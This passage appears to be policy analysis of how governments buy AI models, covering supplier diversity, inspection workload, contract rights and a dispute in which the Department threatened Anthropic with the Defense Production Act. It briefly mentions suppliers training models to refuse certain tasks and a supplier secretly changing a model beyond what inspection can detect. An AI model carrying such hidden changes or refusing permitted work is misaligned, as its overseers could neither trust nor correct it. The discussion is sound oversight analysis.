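Using more suppliers requires more testing, though. If each of eight suppliers delivers two models a year and each model needs a 30-day inspection, the site needs 480 days of inspection a year. It would need at least two test teams working in parallel, or fewer suppliers. Each supplier also adds an update channel that attackers could target. And if all eight train their models to refuse the same kind of task, having eight suppliers doesn't help with that task. A smaller site could choose one main model and keep a tested alternative from a different developer.

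Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security. The memorandum tells agencies to use contract clauses "or other means" to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

An air gap and an approval process already provide most of this for a model in use. The passage doesn't cover a supplier that declines to provide a successor. A customer should also ask for the right to keep using the old version, notice of any new restrictions the supplier trains into the model, and help with moving to a competitor. Anthropic offered such help after the dispute, promising its models at nominal cost and support from its engineers for as long as the transition took and the government permitted it. Agreeing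 on this in advance is safer, because another supplier might not offer it after a dispute.

A contract can't prevent a supplier from secretly changing a model. The Department argued in California that Anthropic could do this to a future model whatever the contract said. Legal compulsion can't prevent this either. In February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. That might have secured the next version of Claude, but from an unwilling supplier, and the Department would have had no better way to check the model for hidden changes.
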